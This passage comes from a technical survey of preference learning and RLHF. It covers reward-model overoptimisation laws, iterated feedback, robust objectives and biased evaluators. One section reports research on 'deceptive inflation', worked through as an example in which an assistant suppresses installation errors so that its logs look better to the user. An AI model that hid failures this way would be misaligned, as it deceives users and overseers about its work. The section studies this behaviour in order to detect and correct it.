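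Greedy sampling also has logarithmic regret here, measured against the strongest opponent. Wu and colleagues proved the first such bound. Wang and colleagues improved the constants, reducing the factor that multiplies the eluder dimension from about 525 million to 15 at β = 0.5. A second bound avoids the eluder dimension, but its factor is (1/β) × e^(3/β), or about 800 at β = 0.5.

Each round of greedy sampling must solve the estimated game, which is difficult for a large model. Popular methods such as INPO avoid this by moving the policy a small step at a time towards responses that beat its current ones. Nan and colleagues constructed a problem on which INPO makes no real progress until it has drawn exponentially many samples in 1/β. Their algorithm ENPO adds a second policy for finding opponents that the data cover poorly, and a term that keeps each update close to the last. Its regret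 grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, and only polynomially in 1/β. However, round t requires on the order of t³ answers. A variant achieves logarithmic regret without the exponential factor, but it must solve the game in every round, as greedy sampling does.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with a simplified version called DENPO. Each method had three rounds with 20,000 prompts per round. The scores are win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks, with language models as judges:

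| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 47.1% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step size | 53.7% | 50.8% |
| DENPO, default step size | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| INPO, eight times the step size | 30.2% | 17.7% |
| DENPO, eight times the step size | 58.3% | 55.1% |

DENPO did no better than INPO at the default step size, but it tolerated much larger steps, which ruined INPO. INPO's default run, with β = 0.0025, improved substantially in three rounds, although the constructed problem would take more than 10⁴¹ samples at that β. The worst case evidently doesn't describe this task, where good responses were not hard to find.

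A reward model supplied all the preferences during training. It gives each response a single score, so the preferences could not form a cycle like the one among the three groups of annotators. The experiment therefore supports DENPO as a training method, but doesn't test it on the kind of preference Nan and colleagues designed it for.

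## Setting how hard to optimise, and when to collect new feedback

After fitting a reward model, a developer must still decide how far the language model should move from the reference policy, and when to stop training and collect more feedback from the annotators. The KL-regularised objective doesn't determine either, because the strength of its penalty has to be chosen beforehand. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from experiments in which a program replaces the annotators, so that researchers can measure true reward at any point.

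### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that later studies copied. They used a *gold reward*, a fixed scoring model with 6 billion parameters, to stand in for the true objective. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and fitted proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to these labels. They then optimised each proxy and scored the results with the gold reward. Gold scores are scaled so that the starting policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold score.

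Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where log is the natural logarithm and α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the penalty strength). The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero when

log d = α/β − 1.

At that point α − β log d equals β, so the peak gold reward is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5. The KL divergence there is about 20 and the gold reward is about 1.8.

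Under this law, overshooting the peak by a given factor loses more reward than falling short by the same factor. A policy that stops at c times the peak distance gets a fraction c(1 − log c) of the peak reward, whatever α and β are. Stopping at half the peak distance gives 85% of the peak reward, stopping at twice the distance gives 61%, and stopping at e times the distance gives none. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore aim short of it.

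In principle, two measurements taken before the peak are enough to predict it, because R/d falls linearly with log d. In the example, gold rewards of 1.00 at d = 1 and 1.45 at d = 2 give α = 1 and β = 0.4. But the prediction is sensitive to noise. If the second measurement were 0.1 too high, the predicted peak would move from d = 4.5 to d = 7.8, and a developer who optimised to that point would get 78% of the maximum gold reward.

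Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold reward followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of that divergence and α and β are constants specific to the method. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL budget that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

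Larger proxies had a smaller β under reinforcement learning, which makes the peak in gold reward later and higher. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Their finding is compatible with that of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose penalty helped greatly compared with unlimited optimisation.

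Methods without a separate reward model show the same hump. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven penalty strengths. In place of gold reward, they used the share of comparisons each model won, with GPT-4 as the judge. The law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the law, so the hump is better established than its exact formula. With weak penalties, most of the runs they followed closely peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

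### What more rounds should add

Gao and colleagues also used their law to estimate the value of collecting new feedback. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a reward model fitted to fresh comparisons. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra rounds add βd log k to the gold reward. At d = 4.5 in the example, four rounds would raise it from 1.8 to 4.3.

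The formula predicts even larger gains if the policy is free to move further. Each round can then continue to its own peak, so k rounds cover k times the distance and produce k times the gain. Ten rounds would reach 18 standard deviations above the starting average, and a hundred rounds would reach 180. Real responses do not improve without limit, so the formula must fail for large k. Gao and colleagues expect it to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

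It also fails when the rounds are very short. With d fixed, splitting the same movement into more and more rounds would yield unlimited reward, because the fitted curve is infinitely steep at d = 0. The researchers who fitted it doubt that it holds there.

### How the amount of feedback limits the gain

The same experiments showed only roughly how much feedback a proxy needs. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold reward. Using four times as many comparisons helped, whereas training four times on the same ones did not. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons.

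Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. Their model has a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer collects M comparisons, choosing the pairs without any knowledge of the rewards, and a policy then picks a relevant response. K is the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy that ignores rewards. However the policy learns from the comparisons,

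average gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the divergence and once by the data.

1. *Divergence.* For any quantity f, its average under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the log of the average of e^f under the second. Take f to be t times the amount by which the chosen reward exceeds the mean. The reference policy picks without regard to reward, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives a gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t is √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K).
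2. *Data.* M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which at most 2pM are relevant on average. The data carry no information about any other response, so picking one brings no gain on average. The gain is therefore at most the average of Z, the largest excess reward among the compared and relevant responses (or zero if none is above the mean). Since e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the same exponential for each of these responses, its average is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). The rest of the argument is as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K.

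The divergence bound also limits where the formula for k rounds can hold. If gold reward is normally distributed under the starting policy, with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at distance d can gain more than √2 × d. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the formula exceeds this limit when each round covers a distance of less than about 0.36, which at a total distance of 4.5 means more than 12 rounds.

The data bound grows extremely slowly. For p = 0.01:

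| Comparisons M | log(1 + 2pM) | Ceiling on the gain | Best-of-n with this KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3σ | n ≈ 550 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ | n ≈ 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ | n ≈ 54,000 |

Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the budget K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

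The theorem doesn't cover that risk because the proxy in their analysis is the exact average of the true reward given the comparisons. The true gain from optimising such a proxy always equals the proxy gain, so optimising beyond the ceiling would bring no benefit but do no harm. In practice, true reward falls because a neural network makes errors that an exact average would not.

To show that a policy can approach the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues rank √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, then pick the highest-ranked relevant one. As M grows, the gain approaches σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). For a fixed p, the two bounds are within the factor of √2 that they claim only in the limit. With p = 0.01 and a million comparisons, the formula gives 2.3σ, about half the ceiling. The same ceiling holds if the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise, and the construction still works, with a smaller constant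 in its guarantee.

Like the bound in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the constants depend on the assumption that the values of similar options are unrelated. A real reward model learns features that many responses share, so it could exceed the ceiling. The theorem also covers only a single batch of comparisons chosen in advance, not later rounds that target the current policy's outputs.

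The experiments are therefore better evidence than the constants. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data ranged from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts for each of ten data sizes, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

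With error-free labels, the curve a + b√(log M) explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in this peak. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. Reweighting the sampled responses by their exponentiated proxy scores, following the KL-regularised formula, gave nearly identical fits.

The fits were weaker with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the error-free ones, and explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M). The two curves are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost exactly linear in log M over this range of data sizes (R² of about 0.998). The data clearly show that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but they support the square root only modestly.

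The fits also describe the peak's height rather than its position, so they don't directly test the advice on K. Humans supplied no labels, and no policy was trained.

### Repeated rounds in practice

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested what new rounds of feedback achieve. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model picked the better answer of each pair, and a new proxy learned from these choices. A policy was then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps. Most variants were run eight times.

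They compared different ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only, a sample from all rounds, or everything so far | Everything so far did best, most clearly at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
| Reward model | Newest model, average score of all models, lowest score of all, or averaged weights | Little difference with small models; with larger ones, average and lowest scores came close to pooling the data |
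| Starting policy | Reference policy, previous policy, or a mixture of their weights | The reference policy was the most reliable |

In the first round, gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergences for every way of combining the data, as long as each round restarted from the reference policy. This was true even when the training set stayed the same size, so feedback on the current policy's responses helped by more than just adding data.

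Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Average scores showed only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that the two moved further apart again at high KL divergence in every round.

The formula for k rounds assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped, so that the distances add up, but the results for the starting policy conflict with this assumption. When Wolf and colleagues continued each round this way, the policy overoptimised in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Mixing the weights of the old and new policies brought steady improvement but did not fix the worst runs.

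Restarting from the reference policy avoids this, but each round then covers the whole distance from that policy again, so the β log k term no longer applies. The benefit comes instead from optimising against a better proxy the second time. The models were tiny by current standards, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that the mixture could catch up if the reward models were larger or there were more rounds.

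### Asking experts for reasons

Unlike a comparison, a written assessment can explain what is wrong with a response. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used such assessments to update the proxy during training. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The proxy was a second copy of the model being trained, with instructions to grade responses.

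One version of the method turns the expert's comments into a rubric, which it adds to the proxy's grading instructions:

1. Train against the proxy for 50 steps.
2. Have the expert score about 100 new responses.
3. If the average score has fallen by less than one standard deviation since the last check, carry on training.
4. Otherwise, collect more assessments from the expert and write a new rubric.

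Another version fine-tunes the proxy to reproduce the expert's written assessments and updates it at fixed intervals. Ye and Benton measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which required on the order of 100,000 scores.

| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback in the proxy | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
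| Fine-tuned, less feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped the weaker model but not Haiku, whose unaided grading was already as good. Nearly all the benefit of a rubric came from its first revision.

The reasons in the expert's comments mattered more than the scores. A proxy that learned only from the comments did as well as one that learned from both, while a proxy that learned only from the scores overoptimised within 200 steps in every round, even with as much data as any version in the table. Picking responses on which the proxy was uncertain, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than picking at random. A language model played the expert throughout, and each method had only one or two runs, so the exact savings could be quite different with human experts.

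Ye and Benton also tracked agreement between the proxy and the expert during training. A response's *advantage* is its score minus the average score for the same prompt. They correlated the proxy's advantages with the expert's within each prompt and averaged the result over prompts. The reason for using this measure is that a small training step changes each response's probability roughly in proportion to its proxy advantage. The expert's average score therefore changes by about

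η × E[expert score × proxy advantage],

where η is the size of the step. This is positive whenever the two sets of advantages correlate positively across the data.

Agreement fell during training, and fell faster for proxies that were easier to exploit. Among proxies built in similar ways, those with higher agreement at the start usually led to better policies. But in later rounds the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. The calculation covers one small step and assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, whereas changing a network's weights affects many responses at once.

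### Forecasting the gain before training

The same covariance can be used to forecast how much people will like the result before anyone trains a model. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, published a method for this in October 2026. It needs a set of items that the proxy has scored and that at least two people have rated. The calculation reweights the items in proportion to e^(t × proxy score), which has the same form as the KL-regularised policy. For a small KL divergence K, the average human rating rises by about

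A√K + BK.

With d = √K this is Ad + Bd², the same shape as the law for best-of-n. Let J be the human rating minus its average, and Z the proxy score in standard deviations from its average. Then

A = √2 × E[JZ] and B = E[JZ²] − (2/3) × E[JZ] × E[Z³].

A√K is the correlation between proxy and rating multiplied by σ√(2K), the divergence ceiling of Aouad and colleagues. B is negative if the gain is levelling off, and its second term corrects for skew in the distribution of proxy scores.

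Suppose a third of the items have a proxy score of −1, a third 0 and a third 1, and people rate these groups 0, 1 and 1 respectively. The proxy scores the top two groups differently even though people rate them equally. A is then 0.577 and B is −0.167. At K = 0.1 the forecast is 0.166, close to the exact gain of 0.164, while A alone would give 0.183. At K = 1 the forecast is 0.41, which is above the maximum possible gain of 0.33.

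Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gain on the rest. The data covered summaries, translations and stories, and the proxies included single human raters and the language model GPT-4o. At K = 0.1, the average error was between 4% and 17% of the average gain. Leaving out B increased the error by 9% to 78%. Some simpler curve-fitting methods predicted the gain about as well, so the main advantage of A and B is that they are easy to interpret.

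The forecast covers only very gentle optimisation. It was checked up to K = 0.1, and even picking the better of two responses usually gives a KL divergence of 0.19. In a small test with DPO, where a second reward model stood in for human raters, the actual gain was 0.021, about half of what ideal reweighting would achieve at the same KL divergence. The forecast missed the actual gain by 0.017 on average, hardly better than predicting no gain.

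The forecast is more useful for deciding whether to use a proxy at all. Choi and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest gain worth having, calculating a lower confidence limit for the forecast, and optimising only as far as the limit stays above that gain. They have not tested how reliable the limit is. If the result is unclear, more ratings may help, and rating 300 items a second time takes only 300 judgments. A few extreme proxy scores can also ruin the estimate of B. In one dataset, corrupting 1% of the scores left the estimate with no useful relation to the original.

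### Allowing for errors in the proxy

A developer can also choose an objective that allows for error in the fitted reward function. Standard robust optimisation maximises the worst-case value over reward functions close to the fitted one, much like the pessimism of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the policy's value and that of the best policy under the same reward function. A policy is therefore not penalised for scoring low under a reward function that gives every policy a low score.

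Suppose the proxy scores three responses at 1, 0.8 and 0, and the absolute errors in these scores add up to at most δ = 0.5.

| Objective | Chance of each response | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Worst-case value | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Worst-case regret | 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Maximising the worst-case value splits the probability evenly between the top two responses, regardless of which one the proxy ranks higher. Minimising regret still gives more probability to the higher-ranked response.

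If a policy gives response i with probability πᵢ, and the proxy scores that response rᵢ, regret is greatest when the proxy has underrated a single response by the full δ. The worst response to underrate is the one with the highest rᵢ − δπᵢ, which is large when a response has a high score but the policy seldom gives it. In the example, the best policy makes this quantity equal for all the responses it uses (1 − 0.35 and 0.8 − 0.15 are both 0.65). In general, every response except the top one gets probability max(0, rᵢ − t)/δ for some threshold t, and the top response gets the rest. As δ grows, t falls and the policy uses more responses, until it is nearly uniform.

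A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the training method estimates this quantity from groups of sampled responses. It then adds a bonus to the proxy score that favours high-scoring, low-probability responses. The allowance for error δ grows with the KL divergence from the reference policy, because a reward model's errors tend to grow as the policy produces responses less like those the reward model was trained on.

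In Wang and colleagues' tests, gold reward peaked at 1.43 with this method. The peak was 1.27 with GRPO and 1.20 with PPO, both standard training methods, and 0.79 with worst-case value. A developer without a gold model would still have to work out when to stop training to reach these peaks.

### When to stop and when to ask again

The proxy score keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall, so a rising score is no reason to continue optimising. Accuracy on past comparisons is little better as a guide. For two of the three methods that Rafailov and colleagues tested, how accurately a trained model ranked pairs of responses had almost no relation to how often the stand-in for human judges preferred its output. The developer therefore needs new judgments of the current policy's output.

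Tracking the average expert score directly is the reliable check that needs the fewest judgments. It takes about 100 per checkpoint, compared with roughly 1,000 to measure agreement between proxy and expert accurately. The average is still noisy. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of 100 has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a two-point fall at one check could easily be chance. Having the experts judge responses to the same prompts each time would reduce this noise. Checking can also become the main use of expert judgments. In their rubric experiments, Ye and Benton used most of their expert samples for checking and for choosing between candidate rubrics.

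When the average has stopped rising, measuring agreement between the proxy score and the true value can help explain why. Choi and colleagues show that, under ideal reweighting, the slope of the true gain is proportional to the covariance between the two under the current policy, so the gain peaks where that covariance reaches zero. A correlation near zero suggests that optimising the proxy further won't help and that it is time to collect new feedback. If the correlation is still clearly positive, the problem may be in the training.

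Other warning signs can be noticed without the expert. In one story-writing run, the expert's score collapsed when the responses suddenly became much longer and began to switch between languages. The proxy can also give almost every response close to its top score, so that it no longer distinguishes good responses from bad. Ye and Benton saw this in later rounds with rubrics, even just after an update.

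A workable routine based on these results would be:

1. Save the policy at every check, because a policy that has overoptimised is hard to repair.
2. When the expert average falls by more than noise would explain, go back to the best saved policy and collect feedback on responses from the latest one, since those show where the proxy is wrong.
3. Refit the proxy to all the feedback so far, and restart training from the reference policy.
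4. Compare the new peak with the last one, and stop collecting feedback when the difference is no longer worth its cost.

In Wolf and colleagues' study, the improvement became small after about three rounds. With a large dataset, it may be small from the start. Under either curve that fits Aouad and colleagues' data, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 would add only about a tenth as much as increasing it from 600 to 300,000.

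## Recognising answers that misstate the true objective

When another round of feedback no longer improves the results, the proxy may have converged on the wrong objective. Feedback moves the proxy towards the objective that the answers imply, and more answers correct only some kinds of error.

Suppose a planner asks travellers to rate the quiet train, worth 10, and the crowded train, worth 9. Each rating has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Now suppose the crowded train also has much better photographs, which add 1.5 points to every rating it receives. The table gives the chance that the quiet train, the better one, gets the higher average rating:

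| Ratings per train | Random error only | Random error and photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 43% |
| 10 | 87% | 29% |
| 100 | 99.98% | 4% |

Collecting more ratings averages out random errors, and would make the right ranking almost certain if those were the only errors. It doesn't average out the effect of the photographs, so the wrong ranking becomes almost certain instead.

Random error can still distort the *size* of a difference. If the quiet train is worth 1 more than the crowded one, travellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model pick it 73% of the time. If a fifth of their answers are flipped at random, the share falls to 64%, and the formula gives a difference in value of only 0.57. The quiet train still ranks higher as long as fewer than half the answers are flipped. This fits the scaling experiments of Aouad and colleagues, where more comparisons kept helping even though a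 third of the labels were wrong.

### Bias in a rare set of contexts

A bias that affects only a few kinds of question barely changes the average quality of the answers, so it is easy to miss. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, asks how many queries a learner needs in that situation. The model has two possible worlds, whose rewards differ only in a fraction α of contexts, the "hard" ones. The best action in a hard context in one world is the wrong action in the other. Answers about hard contexts lean one way or the other by a margin ε, and answers about all other contexts are coin flips. If using the wrong world's policy loses γ on average, then after n queries

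worst-case regret ≥ (γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 2ε × ln((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)).

The proof has three steps:

1. A query is informative only if it concerns a hard context. On average, at most nα of the n queries do.
2. Each informative answer adds at most κ to the KL divergence between the records that the two worlds would produce. (κ is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities ½ + ε and ½ − ε.) The total divergence is therefore at most nακ.
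3. If the divergence is D and the worlds are equally likely, any method of guessing the world from the record is wrong with probability at least e^(−D)/4. A wrong guess costs γ.

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.11γ after 1,000 queries and less than 0.0001γ after 10,000. This bound falls towards zero as queries accumulate, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

Gaikwad's remedy is a *calibration oracle*, which identifies whether a context is hard. The learner asks only about the hard contexts and follows the majority of the answers. Reducing the expected loss to η takes ln(γ/η)/(2ε²) answers. With the same figures, reducing the loss to 1% of γ takes about 230 answers, and the learner must check about 23,000 contexts to find enough hard ones.

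The paper's definition of the bias has a problem. In the second world, the rewards flip and the answers also favour the *worse* action. With two actions, these changes cancel. Suppose the blunt reply is better in the first world, and annotators pick it 60% of the time. In the second world the gentle reply is better, but annotators pick it only 40% of the time, so they still pick the blunt one 60% of the time. Because both worlds produce the same answers, the worst-case regret is at least γ/2 after any number of queries, and knowing which contexts are hard doesn't help. The lower bound remains true but is far too weak, and the guarantee for the oracle fails.

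The mathematics works if the answers favour the better action in both worlds, but such answers are only noisy, and collecting more of them would solve the problem.

To correct for a real bias, the learner needs information about its direction as well as where it occurs. A few trusted answers can provide this. If experts judge hard contexts correctly 90% of the time and independently of each other, a majority of five is right 99% of the time. Five answers are enough in Gaikwad's model because it has only two worlds, with one direction of bias for all the hard contexts. Real annotators might be too generous about medical advice and too harsh about jokes, so each kind of question would need its own check.

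Gaikwad also assumes that the hard contexts never change and that contexts arrive independently. The paper describes planned simulations but reports no results. It suggests finding hard contexts by looking for large errors on an audit set, or for disagreement between two preference models. An audit set helps only if its answers are more trustworthy than the ordinary ones. Two models that learned from the same annotators would probably share the annotators' bias, and so agree where both are wrong.

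### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Missing information is one source of consistent error. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a system can see everything but its evaluator can't.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The last step is to install CUDA, a programming toolkit. The assistant can skip this step, try it with normal logging, or try it while suppressing any error message. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

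Suppose a working installation is worth 4 and skipping is worth 0. A failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4 because the user will later have trouble finding the cause. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user puts the chance of a hidden failure at 25%, so such a log looks worth −1.

| Assistant's choice | True value | Value to the user, judging by the log |
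|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −1 |
| Try with normal logging | 1 | 1 |
| Try and suppress errors | 0 | 1.5 |

Training on this user's choices would teach the assistant to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which a policy looks better than the best one because the user overestimates it by more. In this example, deceptive inflation would not occur if the user put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

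More suspicion doesn't always help, though. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the user distrusts a silent log, the assistant learns to print long logs that the user would rather not read. This is *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up true value to stop the user underestimating it. If the user is very trusting, the assistant learns to skip the installation, because an attempt might fail visibly while skipping it leaves a clean log.

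Lang and colleagues proved that when training on such answers leads to a wrong policy, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They assume that the same events always produce the same log. The wrong policy looks better to the user than the best policy but is worth less, so the user must overestimate it more on balance. Compared with the best policy, either the user's average overestimate is larger, which together with the better appearance is deceptive inflation, or the average underestimate is smaller, which together with the lower true value is overjustification, or both.

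Developers who knew what the user believes on seeing each log could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward, but some uncertainty can remain. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the user thinks the two cases are equally likely, developers can infer only their average value from the answers. An average of 4 is consistent with a value of 4 for each case, but also with 10 for success with errors suppressed and −2 for success with normal logging. A learner that chose 10 and −2 would keep suppressing errors.

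Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four small simulations with known beliefs. Standard training chose a wrong policy in all four, and the corrected version chose the best policy in three. In one of those three, the answers left the true values uncertain, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

Specifying beliefs about every possible sequence of events is impractical. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes a belief as a list of features, with a strength for each. The paper cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and evaluators watching a video thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knew about this mistake could attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering.

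In this model, each piece of behaviour has a list of feature strengths, and its true value is the sum of those strengths, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The evaluator's score is the same sum calculated from the strengths the evaluator believes the behaviour has. The scores determine the true values if every list that can actually occur is a weighted sum of believed lists. For instance, suppose evaluators score one clip in which they think the hand grasped the ball, and another in which they think it grasped the ball and then dropped it. The difference between the scores is the value of dropping it. If they think both things happened in every clip, the scores give only the sum of the two values.

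Lang and Forré also prove that an approximate belief model can be enough, provided it can represent every set of values and scores that the exact model allows and the scores still determine the true values. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this. A larger set of features is more likely to include the ones people use, but it takes more varied evidence to determine the value of each one.

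Most developers would find it simpler to show a few evaluators the complete record and compare their scores with the usual scores. A consistent difference would reveal the bias and its direction.

### Impulsive choices

People can also choose against their own considered interests even when they know exactly what they are getting. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose rational side decides whether to start something and whose impulsive side decides how long to continue.

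In one of Shirali's examples, someone opens a music app while working. She benefits more from calm music, but a favourite singer keeps her listening longer. The app maximises listening time as its proxy, so it counts a long session as approval. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and she listens to it for 10 minutes on average, while the singer is worth 8 and she listens for 40. If she accepts whatever the app offers, it will keep offering the singer.

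To change this, she has to accept the singer less than a quarter of the time. Below that rate, the singer brings the app less listening time than calm music does. Telling the app what she values wouldn't be enough, because the singer would still bring it more minutes.

Refusing has a cost. Suppose most users like the singer, so the app starts with the singer but switches to calm music after one refusal. If she refuses, she gets nothing this time and 10 each time afterwards. If she accepts, she gets 8 every time. Let δ be the weight she gives each interaction relative to the one before it. Refusing is better for her if 10δ > 8. In terms of her effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − δ), this condition is

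horizon > r_calm/(r_calm − r_singer) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5 interactions,

where r is the value of each kind of music to her. Shirali calls this minimum horizon the *burden of alignment*. If she plans further ahead than five interactions, she collects 990 points over 100 interactions. If she doesn't, she collects 800. The threshold rises to 20 if the singer is worth 9.5, so people are least likely to correct small losses, even ones that recur at every interaction. The burden can disappear if enough other users also refuse the singer, because the app may then offer calm music from the start.

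A "not interested" button can lower the threshold, even if pressing it takes some effort. She can show that she is different by pressing it, and still accept the singer almost a quarter of the time. If pressing the button loses her 0.5 points, the required horizon falls from 5 to 4.25. It would fall to about 2 if the singer kept her listening for only 12.5 minutes, so the button helps least with the most tempting content.

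These theoretical results assume that the app already knows how its users behave and that the user knows what everything is worth to her. In practice, many people won't know that they have to refuse things they quite like to get something better. Shirali suggests that platforms could optimise for long-term benefit instead, but they would have to infer it from behaviour. Asking users the next day whether a session was worth their time would be a more direct check and wouldn't require them to plan ahead.

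### Preferences that change

An answer can be well informed and carefully considered but out of date. People often revise what they want as a search shows them what is possible. Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, added a test for such changes to an evolutionary algorithm that periodically asks the decision-maker to rank five designs. After each ranking, the algorithm takes these steps:

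1. Check which of the measurable objectives best explain the new ranking.
2. If one of them is not among the objectives currently in use, add it and treat this as a change in preferences.
3. After a change, discard all earlier rankings. Otherwise, keep them.
4. Learn a utility function from the remaining rankings and use it to guide the search.

The second step can reveal a *hidden objective*, one that matters to the decision-maker but that the algorithm had not been optimising. One version of the method starts with all the objectives and drops those that seem irrelevant.

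Shavarani and colleagues tested the method on standard problems with 4, 10 or 20 objectives, only two of which mattered to the simulated decision-maker. At the third of nine rankings, the decision-maker's preferences shifted by an amount that ranged from nothing to a complete swap of relevant and irrelevant objectives. They ran each configuration 40 times, with three rules for old rankings:

| Rule | Result |
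|---|---|
| Use only the latest ranking | Consistently the worst final designs |
| Keep every ranking | Better final designs than with only the latest ranking |
| Discard old rankings after a detected change | The best final designs at every size of shift |

Detection helped modestly overall. The best version raised the average utility of the final designs from 0.871 without detection to 0.893, and cut the number of objective evaluations by more than 60% after the first ranking.

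Five designs are not much evidence, however. If 18 irrelevant objectives vary independently, there is a 14% chance that at least one of them puts the five designs in exactly the decision-maker's order. Good answers are then thrown away because of a false alarm. An objective can also look irrelevant because all five designs score the same on it. Shavarani and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a little noise to such scores, which helped on some problems but made little difference on others.

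The method also can't find an objective that nobody measures or detect every change in preferences. If a traveller used to care mostly about price and now cares mostly about comfort, and the planner already uses both, the second step finds nothing new. Repeating a few old questions would detect this change. The traveller's preferences have probably changed if the new answers mostly shift towards comfort, but the cause is probably random error if they differ from the old ones about equally in both directions.

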